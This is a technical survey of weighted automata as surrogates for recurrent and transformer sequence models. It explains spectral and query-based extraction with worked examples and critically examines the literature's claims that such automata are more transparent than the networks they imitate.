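# Weighted automata as interpretable surrogates for neural sequence models, and whether their transparency can be justified

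## Sequence models, weighted automata and surrogates

A weighted automaton (WA) assigns a real number to every string of symbols, using a finite set of states with numbers on the states and on the transitions between them. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger introduced the model in 1961. *Feasibility of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (Daviaud and Johnson, 2023) lists later uses in speech processing, image compression and bioinformatics. In the past decade, researchers have also built WAs that imitate neural networks that process sequences, and studied the WAs in place of the networks. The practice rests on the premise that a WA is easier to understand than the network. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) reports finding no formal argument for that premise in the literature. Whether a good argument exists depends first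 on how the two kinds of model process a string.

### What a neural sequence model does

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. The symbols can be letters, DNA bases, or the word fragments ("tokens") that a large language model works with. Some neural sequence models take a string and return a number, such as a score for how positive a review is. Others, such as language models, return the probability of each symbol in the alphabet coming next.

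A next-symbol model also gives a number to each whole string. In their lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023) write the probability of a string as a product. For the string "ab", it is the probability of a at the start, times the probability of b after "a", times the probability that the string ends after "ab". So both kinds of network compute a function from strings to numbers, as does a WA.

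A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a vector of d real numbers, the hidden state, at each step. It consists of a starting vector, a transition function that computes the next hidden state from the previous one and the current symbol, and an output function that computes the answer from the last hidden state. In the Elman network, the simplest common design, the transition function multiplies the previous hidden state by one matrix and a vector for the current symbol by another, adds the results and a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each coordinate.

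An RNN's hidden state can be easy to interpret. Cotterell and colleagues give a toy RNN whose hidden state has two coordinates. Words like "great" and "nice" add 1 to the first, and words like "awful" add 1 to the second. Anyone can read this state because a person chose what its coordinates stand for. In networks used in practice, training sets the coordinates, and they need not correspond to anything people have a word for.

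A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, computes a new vector at each position by taking a weighted mix of information from all positions up to that point, an operation called attention. Its memory of the input therefore grows with the length of the string, whereas an RNN carries forward only a single state of d numbers.

### Finite automata and weighted automata

The WA extends the finite automaton, which only accepts or rejects strings. A finite automaton can be drawn as circles (the states) connected by arrows (the transitions), with a symbol on each arrow. Some states are initial and some are final. The automaton accepts a string if the arrows along some path from an initial state to a final state spell it out.

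A finite automaton is deterministic if it has one initial state and no state has two outgoing arrows with the same symbol. Each string then has at most one path, which a reader can follow step by step. For yes-or-no automata, this restriction does not reduce expressive power, since every non-deterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, though sometimes a much larger one.

A WA gives every arrow a real-valued weight, and every state an initial weight and a final weight. A run on a string is a path through the states that reads the whole string. Its weight is the product of the initial weight of its first state, the weights of its arrows, and the final weight of its last state. The value of the WA on a string is the sum of the weights of all runs on that string. A WA is deterministic if only one state has a non-zero initial weight and no state has two outgoing arrows of non-zero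 weight for the same symbol. The sum then has at most one non-zero term.

The same object has a matrix form. Number the states from 1 to n. Write the initial weights as a row vector α and the final weights as a column vector β. For each symbol, write an n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of the arrow with that symbol from state i to state j, or 0 if there is no such arrow. To evaluate a string, multiply the initial vector by one matrix per symbol, in order, and then by the final vector. For the string "aba" this is

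f(aba) = α · A_a · A_b · A_a · β

A WA with n states and k symbols is thus a list of kn² + 2n numbers and nothing else.

The two recipes agree because of how matrices multiply. The entry of A_a · A_b in row i and column j is a sum over the possible middle states of a two-step path from i to j. Each further matrix makes the paths one step longer, and α and β supply the weights at the two ends. Expanding the whole product therefore gives one term for each sequence of states. That term is the weight of the corresponding run, or 0 if the sequence uses a missing arrow.

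### An automaton that counts a letter

A WA with two states can count how many times the letter a occurs in a string over the alphabet {a, b}. Its initial vector is (1, 0) and its final vector is (0, 1). The matrix A_a has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The matrix A_b is the identity, so multiplying by it changes nothing.

On "aba" the matrix calculation goes as follows.

| Part of the string read | State vector |
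|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) |
| a | (1, 1) |
| ab | (1, 1) |
| aba | (1, 2) |

Multiplying (1, 2) by the final vector (0, 1) gives 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, the number of a's.

The right-hand column shows the state vector, the list of weights that a WA holds, one per state, after it has read part of a string. In this WA both entries are easy to interpret: the first is always 1 and the second is the count so far. In general, the entry for a state is the total weight of all the partial paths that end there. The state vector plays the part that the hidden state plays in an RNN, and the one real difference lies in the update. A WA multiplies by a matrix and stops, whereas an Elman network goes on to apply a nonlinear function. (Linear second-order recurrent networks, which leave that function out, compute exactly the functions that WAs compute.)

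Now the same value by runs. As a diagram, the automaton has a loop at state 1 and a loop at state 2, both available on either letter, and a single arrow from state 1 to state 2, available only on a. All these arrows have weight 1. A run with non-zero weight has to start in state 1 and end in state 2, so it must cross over exactly once, and it can do so only while reading an a. The string "aba" offers two chances:

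- cross on the first letter: 1 → 2 → 2 → 2, with weight 1
- cross on the third letter: 1 → 1 → 1 → 2, with weight 1

The sum is 2. Another run stays in state 1 throughout, but it adds nothing because the final weight of state 1 is 0. Each run with nonzero weight picks out one a, so the sum over runs is the number of a's.

The number of runs therefore grows with the string, and no choice of weights prevents this. A deterministic WA cannot count a's. Because it has finitely many states, its single run on a long string of a's must eventually enter a loop, and every lap multiplies the running product by the same factor r. If a lap takes p letters, the value on k + p letters is r times the value on k letters, for every large k. A counter would need r to equal (k + p)/k, which changes with k. Czerwiński, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2022), in *The boundedness and zero isolation problems for weighted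 automata over nonnegative rationals*, use the one-letter version of this automaton as an example and state the stronger result that no WA of the kind they study can compute the function if its number of runs per string has a fixed upper limit. Requiring determinism therefore limits which functions a WA can compute, although it does not limit which languages a yes-or-no automaton can recognize.

The two recipes also require very different amounts of computation. For a string of ten letters, a WA with 25 states has about 2.4 quadrillion sequences of states. The matrix form needs ten multiplications of a vector by a matrix, or 6,250 multiplications of ordinary numbers, plus 25 at the end. A computer always uses the matrix form, but a person who wants to know where the number came from may well want to see the sequences of states.

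Weights can be negative. If the rows of A_b are instead (1, −1) and (0, 1), the automaton computes the number of a's minus the number of b's. On "ab" it has two runs, with weights 1 and −1, which sum to a value of 0. The output alone does not distinguish this string from one with no runs.

### Hidden Markov models

Such cancellation cannot happen in a hidden Markov model (HMM), because its weights are probabilities, which are never negative. An HMM is a random process that moves between states an observer cannot see and emits a visible symbol at each step. Many different sequences of states can produce the same string, so the probability of the string is again a sum over runs.

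Viewed as a WA, an HMM has only non-negative weights, and these must also satisfy certain rules. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) gives the rules for probabilistic finite automata: the initial weights sum to 1, and at every state the weights of the outgoing arrows and the final weight together sum to 1. Such automata are equivalent to HMMs, and translation in either direction takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The letter counter also has non-negative weights, but it must break these rules because it can output 2, which is not a valid probability.

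The rules give the state vector of a probabilistic automaton a simple meaning. After the automaton has produced part of a string, the entry for each state is the probability that the process emitted exactly those symbols and is now in that state. The entries of a general WA's state vector have no such meaning and can be negative or arbitrarily large.

### Surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate a network and examined in its place. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes the usual method: choose some inputs, record the original model's output for each, and fit the simpler model to those pairs. The fitting does not use the correct answers. Suppose an engineer trains a network to count a's, and the network miscounts after fifty. A good surrogate should also miscount after fifty, because one that kept counting correctly would hide the fault the engineer needs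 to find.

A weighted automaton usually matches the network only approximately. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) point out that RNNs are more expressive than weighted automata, so no procedure can find an exact automaton for every network.

Explanations of a model can be global or local. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) calls a surrogate global if it approximates the original model over the whole training set, and local if it does so only near one input. The same distinction applies to other kinds of explanation. For the letter counter, a local explanation of the value 2 on "aba" might be that the first and third letters contribute 1 each and the b contributes nothing. A global explanation would be the automaton itself, or the sentence "it counts the a's".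 A WA that imitates a network is a global surrogate, since one automaton covers every string. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) describes the global problem as the harder one. One can still compute local explanations from the WA for any string.

One reason to examine a surrogate instead of the network in use is that an outsider could build one even if the network's owner keeps the weights secret. The method of Ayache and colleagues needs neither the training data nor access to the inside of the network. It queries the network on chosen strings, arranges the outputs in a table called a Hankel matrix, and computes a weighted automaton from the table.

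A stronger reason is that some questions concern all strings at once. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes WAs as a route to verifying large language models, notes that a tester who can only query a model may have to try every string up to the length of interest. With 26 letters, there are about 141 trillion strings of length ten. With a WA, we can add up the values of all strings of a given length without listing them. For the letter counter and length ten, we add A_a and A_b, raise the result to the tenth power, and multiply by the initial and final vectors. The total is 5,120 over 1,024 strings, an average of five a's per string, as expected. No comparable general shortcut exists for a network with a nonlinear function at every step.

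Okudono and colleagues mention another use for WAs, measuring how far apart two networks are by the distance between their automata. They also treat the WA as a replacement for the network that takes less compute. In their experiments, on RNNs trained to reproduce randomly generated WAs, the extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. That speed is a good reason to deploy a WA, but it has little to do with understanding the network.

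The remaining reason is readability. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives "enhanced transparency" as the attraction of WAs as abstractions of neural networks. One can draw a WA as a diagram, and the diagram of the two-state letter counter does explain the function it computes. But Ayache and colleagues concede that non-determinism can make a WA hard to read as the number of states grows, and they suggest extracting a smaller automaton, even though it imitates the network less closely.

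## The assumption that weighted automata are transparent

Most papers on extracting WAs from neural networks include only a sentence or two, in the introduction or conclusion, on why a WA should be easy to understand. The rest of the paper covers how to extract the automaton and how closely it matches the network. The claims about transparency also differ. Some apply only to deterministic automata, and some are about what a computer can work out from an automaton that nobody has read.

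### What the extraction papers claim

Ayache and colleagues offer two reasons: people can draw a WA as a graph, and computer scientists have studied WAs so heavily that "both their behavior and their gist are well-understood". But computer scientists understand WAs as a class, and a reader can't learn what distinguishes a particular WA from a theorem that holds for all of them.

In their appendix, Ayache and colleagues draw a five-state WA that they extracted from a network trained on synthetic strings. It imitates the network well, with a perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts strings) within 0.2 percent of the network's. The diagram leaves out every arrow whose weight is below 0.05 in absolute value. Some pruning is understandable, since five states allow 25 arrows per symbol, but the diagram no longer shows quite the same automaton that computes the values. Ayache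 and colleagues also respond to their own worry about large WAs by noting that WAs take less computation to run, which doesn't make a large WA easier to understand.

Okudono and colleagues use the phrase "succinct and interpretable surrogate" for the yes-or-no automata that earlier researchers had extracted from networks. Later in the introduction they call the WA an "interpretable surrogate" too. Both times, they support the description with analyses that a computer runs, so nobody has to read the automaton. For yes-or-no automata they name reachability analysis, which finds the states an automaton can get into, and model checking, which tests whether a system has a formally stated property. For WAs they name a distance measure.

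Their own worked example shows how little reading may yield. It is a WA with three states, small enough to draw in a few centimetres. After the string "ba" its state vector is (50, −14, 7) and its output is 21. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a minute, and will still have no idea what −14 stands for. (They made the example up to illustrate the definitions, so it may not stand for anything.)

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) make the claim more explicitly in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, but about a different model. They extract probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs), in which each state has one probability distribution over the next symbol and each symbol leads to exactly one next state. They write that PDFAs "explicitly list their states, transitions, and weights" and are therefore more interpretable than RNNs, and they cite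 one source in support. An explicit list cannot be the whole reason, since the file that stores a network's weights is also an explicit list. A PDFA is easier to follow because it is in one of a finite number of states at a time, so a reader can process a string by looking up one table entry per symbol.

General WAs lack that feature, and Weiss and colleagues decided against them. They object that WAs are non-deterministic and so "not immediately analogous to RNNs", that they run more slowly than PDFAs, and that the usual extraction method may return a WA whose values are not probabilities. Their paper only weakly supports the claim that WAs in general are transparent, though later authors cite it as if it were about general WAs.

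In *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, Eyraud and Ayache (2021) attribute the opacity of RNNs to their large number of parameters and their combination of nonlinear functions. A weighted automaton has no nonlinear functions, but it can still have many parameters. The automata that best matched their networks had about 175 states on average, which for an alphabet of 20 symbols means more than 600,000 weights, compared with 2 million in the networks' recurrent layers.

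In their conclusion they call the interpretability of automata "well-established", partly because of the graphs, and refer to a 2016 paper for the details. They then grant that non-determinism and negative weights may weaken the case for WAs, and give several replies:

- The singular values of the Hankel matrix fall off quickly. These numbers measure how much each additional state would improve the match, so a quick fall means that a few states do most of the work.
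- A computer can calculate the distance between two WAs, and can decide efficiently whether two WAs compute the same function.
- One can rewrite any WA so that it begins with a deterministic tree, as deep as one likes, and becomes non-deterministic only after that.

Only the rewriting makes a given automaton easier to follow, but the result can be very large. With an alphabet of ten symbols, a tree that covers all strings of up to three symbols has 1,111 nodes, and it amounts to a list of short strings. Eyraud and Ayache did learn from the singular values that their networks behave almost like finite-state machines, but they could see this before anyone had looked at the automaton's states or transitions.

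Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021) use the most cautious wording in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*. They write that, since automata have a graphical representation, "bounding the number of states can help improve interpretability". This compares small automata with large ones, not with the network. They add no argument of their own and cite the same 2016 paper as Eyraud and Ayache.

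### The four properties of Hammerschmidt and colleagues

That paper is by Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016), *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, and it is the nearest thing to an argument in this literature. It lists four properties that help people interpret automata:

1. Automata have an easy graphical representation, as labeled graphs that may contain loops.
2. Their computation is transparent. Each symbol triggers the same kind of step, and a person can check the steps by hand and compare one path with another.
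3. They are generative. A user can sample strings from the model to see what it describes, or put formal queries to it with a model checker.
4. They are well studied, and engineers already use them to design systems, so people can bring what they know to the diagram.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe the models they consider as variants of deterministic finite automata, and the list suits those models well, but it suits general WAs less well. One can still draw a WA as a graph with a number on each arrow. But its output is a sum over paths, so checking one path by hand does not explain the output, and paths with opposite signs may cancel. Sampling works only if the values are probabilities, and extracted WAs can give strings negative values. Only part of the theory carries over, so a user has to check each theorem. For example, a WA is not guaranteed to have a deterministic equivalent.

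Their case studies are the best evidence that automata can help people understand a system. In one, researchers learned a state machine from a printer's control software. Looking at the diagram let them identify deadlocks that are hard to see in the raw data and helped reveal bugs the developers had not known about. In another, an automaton learned from gene activity in yeast matched the known cell cycle. In the group's own work on car drivers, loops in the automaton corresponded to following another car at short, intermediate and long distance.

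A skeptic about automata has to explain these real successes. But the automata modeled a printer, yeast cells and drivers, not neural networks. The readers already knew a lot about the systems, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues report no comparison with equally expert readers using some other model. They also write that interpretation is "not a feature inherent in the models or the algorithms themselves" but depends on the need and intention of the user. That fits badly with a later citation of the paper for the view that the interpretability of automata is well established.

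### The missing formal argument

When Marzouk and de la Higuera reported in 2024 that a formal argument was missing, they were referring to the extraction papers, citing work by Okudono, Weiss, Lacroce, Eyraud and their co-authors. They write that an "implicit assumption" motivates all of this work, namely that WAs "enjoy better transparency than their neural counterparts".

Marzouk and de la Higuera are right about the formal argument. Calling the assumption "implicit" is less accurate, since Eyraud and Ayache state it openly and Weiss and colleagues state a version of it for PDFAs. Marzouk and de la Higuera's version is also broader than most of the claims in the cited papers, because it covers WAs of every size, with any amount of non-determinism.

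To "shed some light" on the issue, they prove a theorem about SHAP values, which divide a model's output among the positions of its input. The theorem states that a WA's SHAP values can be computed exactly in polynomial time, under certain assumptions about where the input strings come from. This is a formal argument for one useful property of WAs, but whether that property amounts to transparency depends on how transparency is defined, and the theorem cannot establish which definition is right.

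A year later, the same two researchers wrote *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* with Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz. The paper cites the same four lines of work for the "enhanced transparency" of WAs but does not repeat the 2024 caveat beside the phrase. A reader who starts with the 2025 paper could easily take the transparency of WAs for an established result.

### What transparency could mean

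Other models had also been assumed to be transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically" and that the word often means different things in different papers. Lipton distinguished three notions of transparency, which apply to the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trains it.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton suggests that this requires a person to be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks people can disagree by only several orders of magnitude. WAs vary enough in size to affect whether a person could do this. A five-state WA requires 25 multiplications per symbol, which a patient person can do in under a minute. A 175-state WA requires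 30,625, which would take eight and a half hours at one multiplication per second.

Simulatability also requires both that a model be small and that it be quick to run, and a large model can still be quick to run. Lipton's example is a decision tree, where a single input visits only one path from the root to a leaf. PDFAs work the same way. Eyraud and Ayache remark that the method of Weiss and colleagues can return automata with thousands of states. A person could follow one string through such an automaton with one lookup per symbol, but could not keep the whole automaton in mind.

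*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node of a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The two-state letter counter passes this test. Lipton warns against accepting such explanations too quickly. In a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. Either weight looks meaningful, so a reader who saw only one model would not suspect a problem.

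*Algorithmic transparency* is about training. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but when Lipton wrote, nobody could guarantee this for deep networks. The case for WAs is strong on this kind of transparency. The formulas that Ayache and colleagues use exactly recover a smallest WA for the function, provided that one exists and that the part of the Hankel matrix they fill in is large enough. Lacroce and colleagues prove that their method comes arbitrarily close to the best automaton of a chosen size as it uses more of the Hankel matrix, although only for strings over a one-letter alphabet. Such guarantees are a reason to trust the extraction, but they do not help someone understand what the finished automaton does.

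### Four claims and their tests

Neither Lipton's notions nor the four properties quite fit a surrogate. Lipton mostly considers models that people use directly, so the question of whether a model matches another one does not arise. Hammerschmidt and colleagues list graphs, which people read, alongside model checking, which computers do. For WAs that stand in for networks, it is more useful to split the transparency assumption into four claims, each of which a specific kind of evidence could support or refute.

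| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning: the function determines the states and weights, up to renaming the states | A theorem that two smallest WAs with the same value on every string differ only in the names of their states | Two such WAs that differ in more than names |
| Traceability: a person can follow how the model reaches an output | An experiment in which people explain or predict outputs better with the WA than with the network | The same experiment with no gain, or a proof that a reader must inspect more runs than anyone could |
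| Query tractability: a computer can answer stated questions about the model in time polynomial in its size | For each question, an algorithm with a proven polynomial time limit | A proof that no algorithm answers the question, or that it is NP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |
| Fidelity: what is found about the surrogate also holds, within a known error, for the network | A limit on the gap between the two models, with a proof that the finding survives a gap of that size | A finding that is true of the WA and false of the network by more than the stated error |

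Fixed meaning is a weaker requirement than decomposability, because the function could determine every weight even if the weights correspond to nothing that people have a word for. But if the claim of fixed meaning fails, any interpretation of a particular state is doubtful. Two analysts could extract WAs of the smallest possible size from the same network, find that the two agree on every string, and give incompatible accounts of what "state 3" does. The comparison is restricted to the smallest WAs because useless states can be added to any automaton.

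Traceability is the one claim that needs experiments on people, and the extraction papers include none. Ayache and colleagues measured perplexity and how well the WA ranks the likely next symbols. Weiss and colleagues, and Eyraud and Ayache, used a similar ranking score and measured how often the automaton predicted the wrong next symbol. Okudono and colleagues tested accuracy, speed and whether their method works on a network that no WA can match exactly. All of these evaluations compare an automaton with a network or with data. To test traceability, researchers would give people a string and ask them, for instance, which single-letter change would raise the output most. Mathematics can also help by setting limits on how many runs a reader has to look at.

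Query tractability has to be claimed separately for each question, such as equivalence or SHAP values, because a WA may be tractable for some questions and not for others. It also has the clearest evidence of a contrast with networks. Eyraud and Ayache cite a 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues showing that no algorithm can decide equivalence in general for a simple kind of RNN with a single layer and rational weights. For WAs, the same problem is tractable. Fast algorithms don't guarantee understanding, since a WA with a thousand states may be unreadable even if every query about it can be answered quickly. This counts against promises of a readable model, but it matters less if the user has a definite question, such as whether a new version of a model computes the same function as the old one.

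Fidelity matters only because the WA is a surrogate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says that an explanation is usually a separate model that should replicate "most of the behavior" of a black box. The problem is the behavior it does not replicate. Ayache and colleagues found an example in sensor data on fuel consumption in trucks. Their larger WAs gave negative values, which they treat as probability zero, to more than 40 percent of the test strings, but the perplexity stayed close to the best possible. They explain, plausibly, that the network must have given those strings extremely low probabilities. The WA is therefore fine as an approximation of the distribution. But if an engineer used it to find which sequences of sensor readings have probability zero under the network, the result would wrongly include all of those strings. No sequence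 has probability zero, because the network's last layer gives every symbol a probability above zero.

### One automaton or the whole class

The word "better" makes the transparency assumption a comparison, so its truth depends on which models are compared. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep enough tree. Similarly, if transparency means that a person can follow the calculation, not every WA is more transparent than every RNN, since a WA with thousands of states is harder to follow than an RNN with two hidden units.

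The classes also overlap. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) proves that linear second-order RNNs compute the same functions as WAs. Eyraud and Ayache add that the smallest WA for a function has as many states as the corresponding network has hidden neurons. If WAs are transparent as a class, then so is this class of neural networks. Any general advantage of WAs must therefore come from their linearity, not from calling the coordinates "states" and drawing arrows between them, since one could do the same for the network.

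Some of the four claims can be made about a whole class of automata. A uniqueness theorem covers automata of every size, and a polynomial time limit describes only how the work grows as models get larger. Neither guarantees much about a single WA. A polynomial algorithm can be too slow at 10,000 states, and a question that is NP-hard in general may be easy for an automaton with five states. Traceability depends on the particular automaton, including its size. Fidelity is a property of one surrogate paired with one network, so a good match with one network does not guarantee a good match with another.

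To justify reading a WA in place of a network, the user needs a single WA that is both traceable and faithful. It is not enough for a small WA to be traceable and a large one to be faithful. Encouragingly, Eyraud and Ayache report that WAs with few states often come close to the best match they could find. They computed a suitable number of states for each network from its singular values, and on most of the synthetic problems it was between 8 and 30. Their results also include failures. On one of those problems they computed nine states, a size that a person might hope to read, but the nine-state WA's ranking score was 0.52 below that of the best WA, on a scale from 0 to 1.

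## How weighted automata are extracted from neural networks

Researchers mainly extract weighted automata from networks by factoring a table of the network's outputs, querying the network until they find no more disagreements between it and the automaton, or clustering its hidden states. Nearly all the experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and use recurrent networks that are tiny by today's standards, so they are mostly of historical interest. A 2026 paper extends the factoring method to transformers but includes no experiments.

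### The Hankel matrix and its rank

The table of outputs is a block of the Hankel matrix. The Hankel matrix of a function f has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v, and the entry in row u and column v is f(uv), the value of f on the joined string. The full matrix is infinite, so people work with a finite block. Here is one for the letter counter.

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix a | Suffix b |
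|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The row for b equals the row for the empty prefix, because reading b changes nothing. The row for aa is twice the row for a, minus the row for the empty prefix. More generally, the row for any prefix with k a's is k times the row for a, minus k − 1 times the row for the empty prefix. Every row is therefore a sum of multiples of the same two rows, so the matrix has rank 2, however large it is.

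The letter counter also has two states, and it could not have fewer. Ayache and colleagues restate a theorem from the early 1970s: a WA can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest number of states such a WA can have. The Hankel matrix of the function that counts a's has rank two.

Half of the theorem has a short proof. To evaluate uv, a WA with n states computes its state vector after u, then multiplies it by the matrices for v and the final vector. If the state vectors form the rows of a table P, one per prefix, and the remaining products form the columns of a table S, one per suffix, then H = P · S. Since P has n columns, the rank of H is at most n. The other half of the theorem constructs an automaton from a factored table, and it is the basis of spectral extraction.

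### Spectral extraction step by step

The procedure of Ayache and colleagues has four steps.

1. Choose prefixes and suffixes. They draw random strings, and add all prefixes of each string to the rows and all its suffixes to the columns.
2. Fill the block. They query the network on every prefix joined to every suffix. For each symbol σ they also fill a second table, H_σ, with σ inserted between the prefix and the suffix.
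3. Reduce the rank. A singular value decomposition writes H as a sum of rank-1 tables, from the largest to the smallest. The first r of them add up to the closest possible table of rank r, which comes already factored as P · S.
4. Recover the automaton from these formulas, in which ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse (the ordinary inverse, if there is one):

initial vector = (row of H for the empty prefix) · S⁺

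final vector = P⁺ · (column of H for the empty suffix)

A_σ = P⁺ · H_σ · S⁺

The last formula works because adding the symbol σ in the middle of the string adds the matrix A_σ in the middle of the product. So H_σ = P · A_σ · S, and multiplying by the pseudo-inverses of P and S leaves A_σ.

For the letter counter, two prefixes and two suffixes are enough: the empty string and a. H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2), and H_a has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3). One way to factor H is to give P the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and S the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The formulas then return the initial vector (1, 0), the final vector (0, 1), and a matrix A_a with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). This is the original letter counter, correct on strings of every length, and it took only the values of eight strings of at most three letters. (Other factorizations give other weights for the same function.)

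Exact recovery requires that the block have the same rank as the whole infinite matrix, and that r be no smaller than that rank. When r is too small, the result can be much worse than the table suggests. The singular values of the small block above are 2.41 and 0.41. If we keep only the first, we get a WA with one state, which gives 0.35, 0.60 and 1.03 on strings with zero, one and two a's. These values are crude, but they do increase with the number of a's. On a string of ten a's, however, the WA gives about 74, because with one state it can only multiply, so its values grow exponentially rather than linearly.

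A trained network generally has no finite rank, so the user has to choose r. Extraction can also require many queries. With 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and 20 symbols, there are 21 tables with 13.4 million cells in all, although many strings appear in more than one cell.

### What the spectral experiments found

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on 48 synthetic problems from PAutomaC, a competition on learning probabilistic automata, and on two real datasets. The strings for each synthetic problem came from a probabilistic automaton or HMM with 6 to 73 states and an alphabet of 4 to 23 symbols. They trained a recurrent network on each problem and extracted WAs with up to 100 states. For each problem, they report the best combination of rank and table size, chosen on the same strings they use for scoring, so the results slightly overstate how well the method performs.

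Measured by perplexity, the WAs do about as well as the network on all but two problems. The network's perplexity divided by the WA's (1 means they do equally well, and less than 1 means the WA does worse) is 0.37 on problem 9, 0.75 on problem 18, and between 0.93 and 1.05 on the rest.

The WAs are less consistent at ranking next symbols. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measures ranking quality by comparing the WA's five most likely next symbols with the network's, and equals 1 if the WA's choices are as good as possible. On the competition's test strings, NDCG is above 0.9 for 28 of the 47 problems in the results table, above 0.8 for another seven, and below 0.6 for six.

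The two measures disagree sharply on problem 34, where the perplexity ratio is 0.999 but the NDCG is only 0.57. The WA with the best perplexity gives negative values to 41 percent of the test strings. Ayache and colleagues replace each negative value with 10⁻³⁰ before computing perplexity, so the good score implies, as it did for the truck data, that the network gives those strings tiny probabilities. Problem 34 is an extreme case, but the share of negative values is above 30 percent on nine of the 47 problems and rounds to zero on five.

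The choice of measure also affects how large the automaton has to be to score best. On problem 45, the WA with the best perplexity has two states, and the one with the best NDCG has 62. On problem 41, they have 6 and 85 states. Someone who wants a small diagram can therefore find one that scores almost perfectly by choosing perplexity as the measure. The smaller WA may also be close to the best on NDCG, but the best-case results don't establish that.

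The real datasets were English verbs, spelled out letter by letter, and the truck sensor data. On the truck data, the WAs' perplexity was around 1.35, close to the network's 1.25, but it fluctuated as the rank increased. On the verbs, doubling the table from 400 to 800 prefixes and suffixes clearly improved the NDCG, so the smaller table had lacked useful information.

These experiments show that a linear model can come close to a trained nonlinear one, which was not obvious in advance. But a small automaton or HMM generated the training data for the synthetic problems, so a network that learned its task well would be close to a low-rank function. The real datasets are a better test of whether networks in general are close to low-rank functions, but the experiments included only two.

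### Learning by queries and counterexamples

Spectral extraction fixes its rows and columns in advance, whereas query learning uses mistakes to decide which strings to add. The approach goes back to L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning deterministic yes-or-no automata from a teacher. The learner can ask for the value of one string (a membership query) or propose an automaton (an equivalence query). The teacher either accepts the proposed automaton or returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong. The learner uses the counterexample to extend its table and tries again.

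L\* proposes an automaton once the table is closed, meaning that adding a symbol to any prefix in the table leads to a row that is already there. Each distinct row becomes a state. The letter counter's table would never close, because every further a produces a new row. The weighted version of the algorithm, by Balle and Mohri, only requires the new row to be a linear combination of existing rows. The rows for the empty prefix and for a are then enough, and the coefficients become weights. Since the row for aa is 2 times the row for a minus the row for the empty prefix, reading an a in the second state leads back to that state with weight 2 and to the first state with weight −1. The resulting automaton counts a's correctly, although it differs from the one we started with.

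When a network is the teacher, answering a membership query only requires running the network. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2025) notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a WA and an RNN compute the same function. All the methods therefore search for counterexamples and accept the automaton if they find none.

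Okudono and colleagues use the network's hidden states to direct the search for counterexamples. Each tested string gives two vectors, the network's hidden state and the current WA's state vector, and they fit a regression that predicts the second from the first. The search starts from the empty string and extends strings one symbol at a time. It gives priority to strings whose predicted state vectors are far from those of strings already tested, and stops extending a string when enough tested strings have vectors close to its own. A string is a counterexample if the two models' outputs on it differ by 0.05 or more. The search accepts the WA when no candidates remain or when it reaches a string longer than 20 symbols, a limit included because the search might otherwise never stop.

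They evaluated the method on networks trained to reproduce randomly generated WAs with 10 to 20 states and outputs between 0 and 1. The better of their two settings had a mean squared error of 0.00044, or a typical error of about 0.02. A plain breadth-first search took about the same time and had a marginally lower mean squared error of 0.00042. The regression helped when the training strings followed a restrictive pattern. In that case, a broad search can spend much of its time on strings unlike any in the training data, where the network's behavior is arbitrary.

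The extracted WAs were usually a few times larger than the originals. For networks trained on 20-state WAs with 15 symbols, they had 38 states on average, although 20 would have been enough for the function the network was meant to learn. The extracted WAs still ran roughly 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though the networks ran on a graphics processor and the WAs on an ordinary one.

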